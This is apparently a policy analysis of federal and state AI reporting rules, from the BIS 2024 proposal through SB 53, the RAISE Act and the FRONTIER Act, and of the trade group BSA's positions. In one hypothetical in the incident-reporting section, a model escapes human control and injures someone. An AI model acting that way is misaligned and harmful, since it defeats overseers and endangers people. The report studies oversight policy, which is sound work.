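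SIIA explained that encrypting email attachments is not enough, because if a company emails a file and its password separately, someone who breaks into the recipient's inbox gets both. It suggested a portal like the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses to collect software makers' security statements. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. Since the rule's supporters and its industry critics both suggested replacing email, BIS would have had little reason to keep it in a final version.

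A secure portal protects reports on their way to BIS, but the stored reports would still be a valuable target. Although they would not contain model weights, a thief could learn from them which models had dangerous abilities, what safeguards the developers had added and how each company guarded its weights, and then choose the easiest company to attack. Frequent updates would keep the information useful to a thief, because descriptions of a company's defenses become outdated as those defenses change.

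SIIA wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated system, restrict who could open it and make it hard to copy out. CCIA asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule. Publishing every detail would help attackers, but BIS could have named the security standard it would meet and promised to tell companies about any breach. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for steps to keep its answers secure.

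Both associations also asked BIS to collect less, which would reduce burden and risk. BIS could have assessed a company's security from an independent audit and a description of its main protections, without holding a list of unfixed weaknesses. Its officials could also have used the DPA's inspection power to read the most dangerous test results at the company and take away only the conclusions. That would have required more staff time and made developers harder to compare, but it would have left no central file of those results to steal.

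## What became of the rule and of BSA's position

BIS does not appear to have ever issued a final rule. FR Tracker, a website that matches proposed rules with their final versions, shows none for this proposal. BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period on 11 October 2024 and the change of president on 20 January 2025.

BIS never made the proposed rule final, so no company had to send quarterly notices under it. Agencies normally respond to the main comments when they publish a final rule. Without a final rule, there is no public record of whether BIS would have replaced email with a secure portal, accepted reports twice a year or clarified who possesses a rented cluster.

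It is less clear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. The rule's entry (RIN 0694-AJ55) in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of regulations in preparation, should show whether BIS withdrew it or just stopped working on it. The agenda lists withdrawn rules as "completed" and rules on which an agency expects to do nothing for 12 months as "long-term", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. Companies have no duty to report in either case. To revive the proposal, BIS would probably have to ask for comments again, because the thresholds and the reasons for the rule date from 2024.

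### What Trump's revocation left in place

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The proposal to make AI developers file quarterly reports was an obvious candidate for such action.

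In the proposed rule, BIS cited three sources of authority: the DPA, a 2012 executive order that delegated the President's powers under it, and Biden's order. Trump revoked only the third, which had instructed Commerce to collect the reports. BIS could still have sent AI developers a mandatory survey, as it had in January 2024, but it no longer had to.

Congress had set section 705 of the DPA, along with most of the act, to expire on 30 September 2025, so a new reporting rule under that section would depend on Congress having extended the date. Expiry would be a bigger obstacle than the revocation, because a president can issue a new order but cannot restore a lapsed power without Congress.

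No evidence shows that BSA influenced any of this, and the election is enough to explain it. In July 2024, two months before BIS proposed the rule, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber of Commerce had asked BIS for fewer reports and better protection of the data, so the result went further than they had asked.

### California and New York

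Two states then enacted AI laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, making California the first state to impose specific transparency duties on AI companies, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after agreeing with legislators to amend it substantially.

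SB 53 has the same threshold as the BIS proposal, 10^26 operations, but is clearer about how to count them. A developer must add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, which closes the gap that BIS left for developers who train a model in stages. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have to count the original developer's operations too. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts most small companies from them.

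These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the state, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The reports to the state summarize the risks of models that a developer uses internally. They are due every three months, which is close to BIS's quarterly calendar, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

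BSA had opposed the bill. It wrote to the California Assembly's appropriations committee on 21 August 2025, objecting that the bill regulated the largest models regardless of how people used them. BSA thought that using a model to support a hospital called for different precautions than using one to suggest recipes. This objection would apply equally to the BIS rule, but it is weaker against both measures than it sounds. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the danger exists before anyone decides what to use the model for, and the developer is best placed to test for it.

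BSA's complaints about incident reports were more precise. The draft required companies to report any unauthorized access to model weights, and BSA gave the example of an employee who gained access through a clerical error and changed nothing. BSA also said the 15-day deadline ran from "discovery" without specifying whether that meant suspecting an incident, reasonably believing one had occurred, or confirming it. It expected that companies would therefore report too much and divert staff from dealing with incidents to writing about them.

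Legislators changed several of these provisions before the bill passed. Under California's final law, unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so BSA's clerical-error example no longer qualifies. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, which BSA had called premature, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. There is no evidence that BSA's letter caused these changes, but the enacted law was considerably closer to what BSA wanted than the draft it had opposed.

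BSA made similar complaints about New York's RAISE Act. In a statement on 13 June 2025, BSA (2025) called the bill's incident reporting "vague and unworkable". It also signed a letter against the bill with CCIA, SIIA and others, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories preferred industry best practices, research into AI safety and enforcement of existing laws. In their comments to BIS, however, CCIA and SIIA had asked it to change mandatory reporting but not to abandon it.

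Under the agreement with New York's legislators, developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Counting the 72 hours from the company's determination largely answers the question BSA had raised about "discovery" in California, but it also lets a company delay its report by taking longer to decide.

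Incident reports and scheduled reports give the government different information. Suppose a company had sent BIS its answers on 31 May, and on 20 June one of its models escaped human control and injured someone. The company's next notice would have been due on 15 July. If BIS had then sent its questions on 1 August, the company could have waited until 31 August to describe the event, 72 days after it happened. New York would expect a report within 72 hours of the company concluding that an incident had occurred. But incident reports would not tell either state about a large training run planned for the autumn, which BIS would have known about in advance.

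### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill would give Commerce permanent power to regulate frontier developers, so the reporting duty would no longer depend on the DPA or on an executive order that the next president could revoke. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and registrations, and license outside auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office.

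The bill again uses the 10^26 threshold, which Commerce could adjust by rule, and places more duties on larger developers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the largest would also have to hire licensed auditors, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Commerce would also write criteria for modified models, which could settle how to treat companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

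According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, the audits would take place at least every six months. A developer would have 14 days to respond to an assessment, the auditor would have seven days to give an opinion, and a report to the Under Secretary would be due within 30 days. For the few companies affected, the audits could easily take more work than BIS's questionnaires, because auditors would need prompt access to unredacted material.

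| | BIS proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | Model above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Amended to follow California more closely | Model above 10^26 operations; more duties for larger developers |
| Frequency | Quarterly | Incidents within 15 days or 24 hours; internal-use summaries about every three months | Incidents within 72 hours | Incident reports; audits at least every six months for the very largest |
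| Content | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, red-team results | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, internal-use risks | Safety framework, incidents | Safety framework, incidents, audit findings |
| Confidentiality | All answers confidential under the DPA | Framework public; incident and internal-use reports exempt from records requests | Framework public | Framework public; audit reports exempt from records requests |

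None of these measures replaces the cluster reports. The proposed rule would have required a cloud provider to report its largest clusters to BIS even if it trained no frontier model of its own, but the state laws and the FRONTIER Act concern developers. This spares data center operators the reporting, but leaves the government knowing less about the country's computing power than it would have under the rule.

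The later measures also separate public information from secret information more clearly than BIS did. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law and requires officials who pass reports to other agencies to consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack. BIS had not explained how it would share reports with other agencies. The FRONTIER Act would exempt audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the kind of protection CCIA and the Chamber had wanted from BIS. But it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, and each office that did so would be another place from which someone could steal them.

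Another federal proposal, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further on incidents. The June draft from Rep. Moran's office includes near misses, in which only luck or someone else's actions, not the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. Such reports would be valuable because a near miss reveals a failed safeguard before anyone is hurt. They would also depend heavily on a company's judgment about what might have happened, and BSA had criticized this kind of vagueness in California and New York.

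### Where BSA moved and where it did not

In January 2026 Craig Albright, BSA's head of US government relations, suggested in BSA's *Preemption With Precision* that a federal law could require developers of frontier models that posed certain risks to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it. He noted that this generally matched what California and New York already required. Five months earlier BSA had called California's bill "extremely prescriptive".

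BSA's condition was that a federal law on a given issue should override state laws on the same issue. It had already wanted a single national law in August 2025, but it had since become willing to accept mandatory duties for frontier developers as part of one. The timing suggests that it changed its position because two large states had passed similar laws. The biggest developers now had to write and publish frameworks anyway, so a matching federal law would add little work and would protect them from further state versions.

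On scope, BSA moved closer to the reasoning behind the BIS rule. Albright wrote that risks such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction were often best handled at the federal level. In July 2026, BSA (2026) asked the Senate Commerce Committee for narrow safeguards on frontier models that pose national security risks. BIS had given much the same reason for wanting red-team results. BSA treated these models as an exception, and still wanted most AI regulation to depend on how companies use a model and on their role in building or selling it.

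BSA's view of incident reporting changed less. The concerns it raised about both state bills in 2025 were similar to those in its September 2024 comments to NIST. Albright mentioned incident reporting when describing California's law but left it out of the duties Congress might impose. BSA also continued to oppose audits in California. In a statement against two bills there, SB 813 and AB 1405, it said the state was creating an auditing regime before the necessary standards existed.

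Given these views, BSA reacted surprisingly warmly to the discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. On 4 June 2026, BSA (2026) called that draft, the Great American AI Act by Obernolte and Trahan, "credible and substantive". *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. BSA had told California in 2025 that nearly identical wording was too broad and perhaps impossible to measure. BSA was evidently willing to negotiate over a federal bill whose main elements it had opposed in a state bill, though its praise for an early draft does not mean it approved of every clause.

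BSA's 2025 letters also show its views on confidentiality, for which evidence from 2024 is missing. BSA warned both states that publishing detailed safety protocols would give attackers a roadmap, and it told California that auditors might expose trade secrets and personal data. It complained in particular that the California draft did not protect confidential information in the audit summaries sent to the state. BSA would probably have preferred the BIS proposal to the state bills on this point, because the proposal required no publication or outside audit and BIS promised to keep the answers secret. By January 2026 BSA accepted some disclosure of safety frameworks, but its phrase "relevant information" leaves room to keep the sensitive parts private.

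BSA also speaks for members that use other companies' models. In December 2026 it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, citing their lower cost to businesses (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A reporting duty need not restrict such models. But BIS planned to ask who possesses the weights and how the developer guards them, and those questions make little sense once the developer has published the weights.

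The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws may now be the main obstacle to BSA's support. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers could then face federal audits as well as stricter rules in California or New York, which is the outcome BSA wanted a national law to prevent. BSA praised the first draft more than five months before this change, so its praise is weak evidence of whether it would support the revised bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
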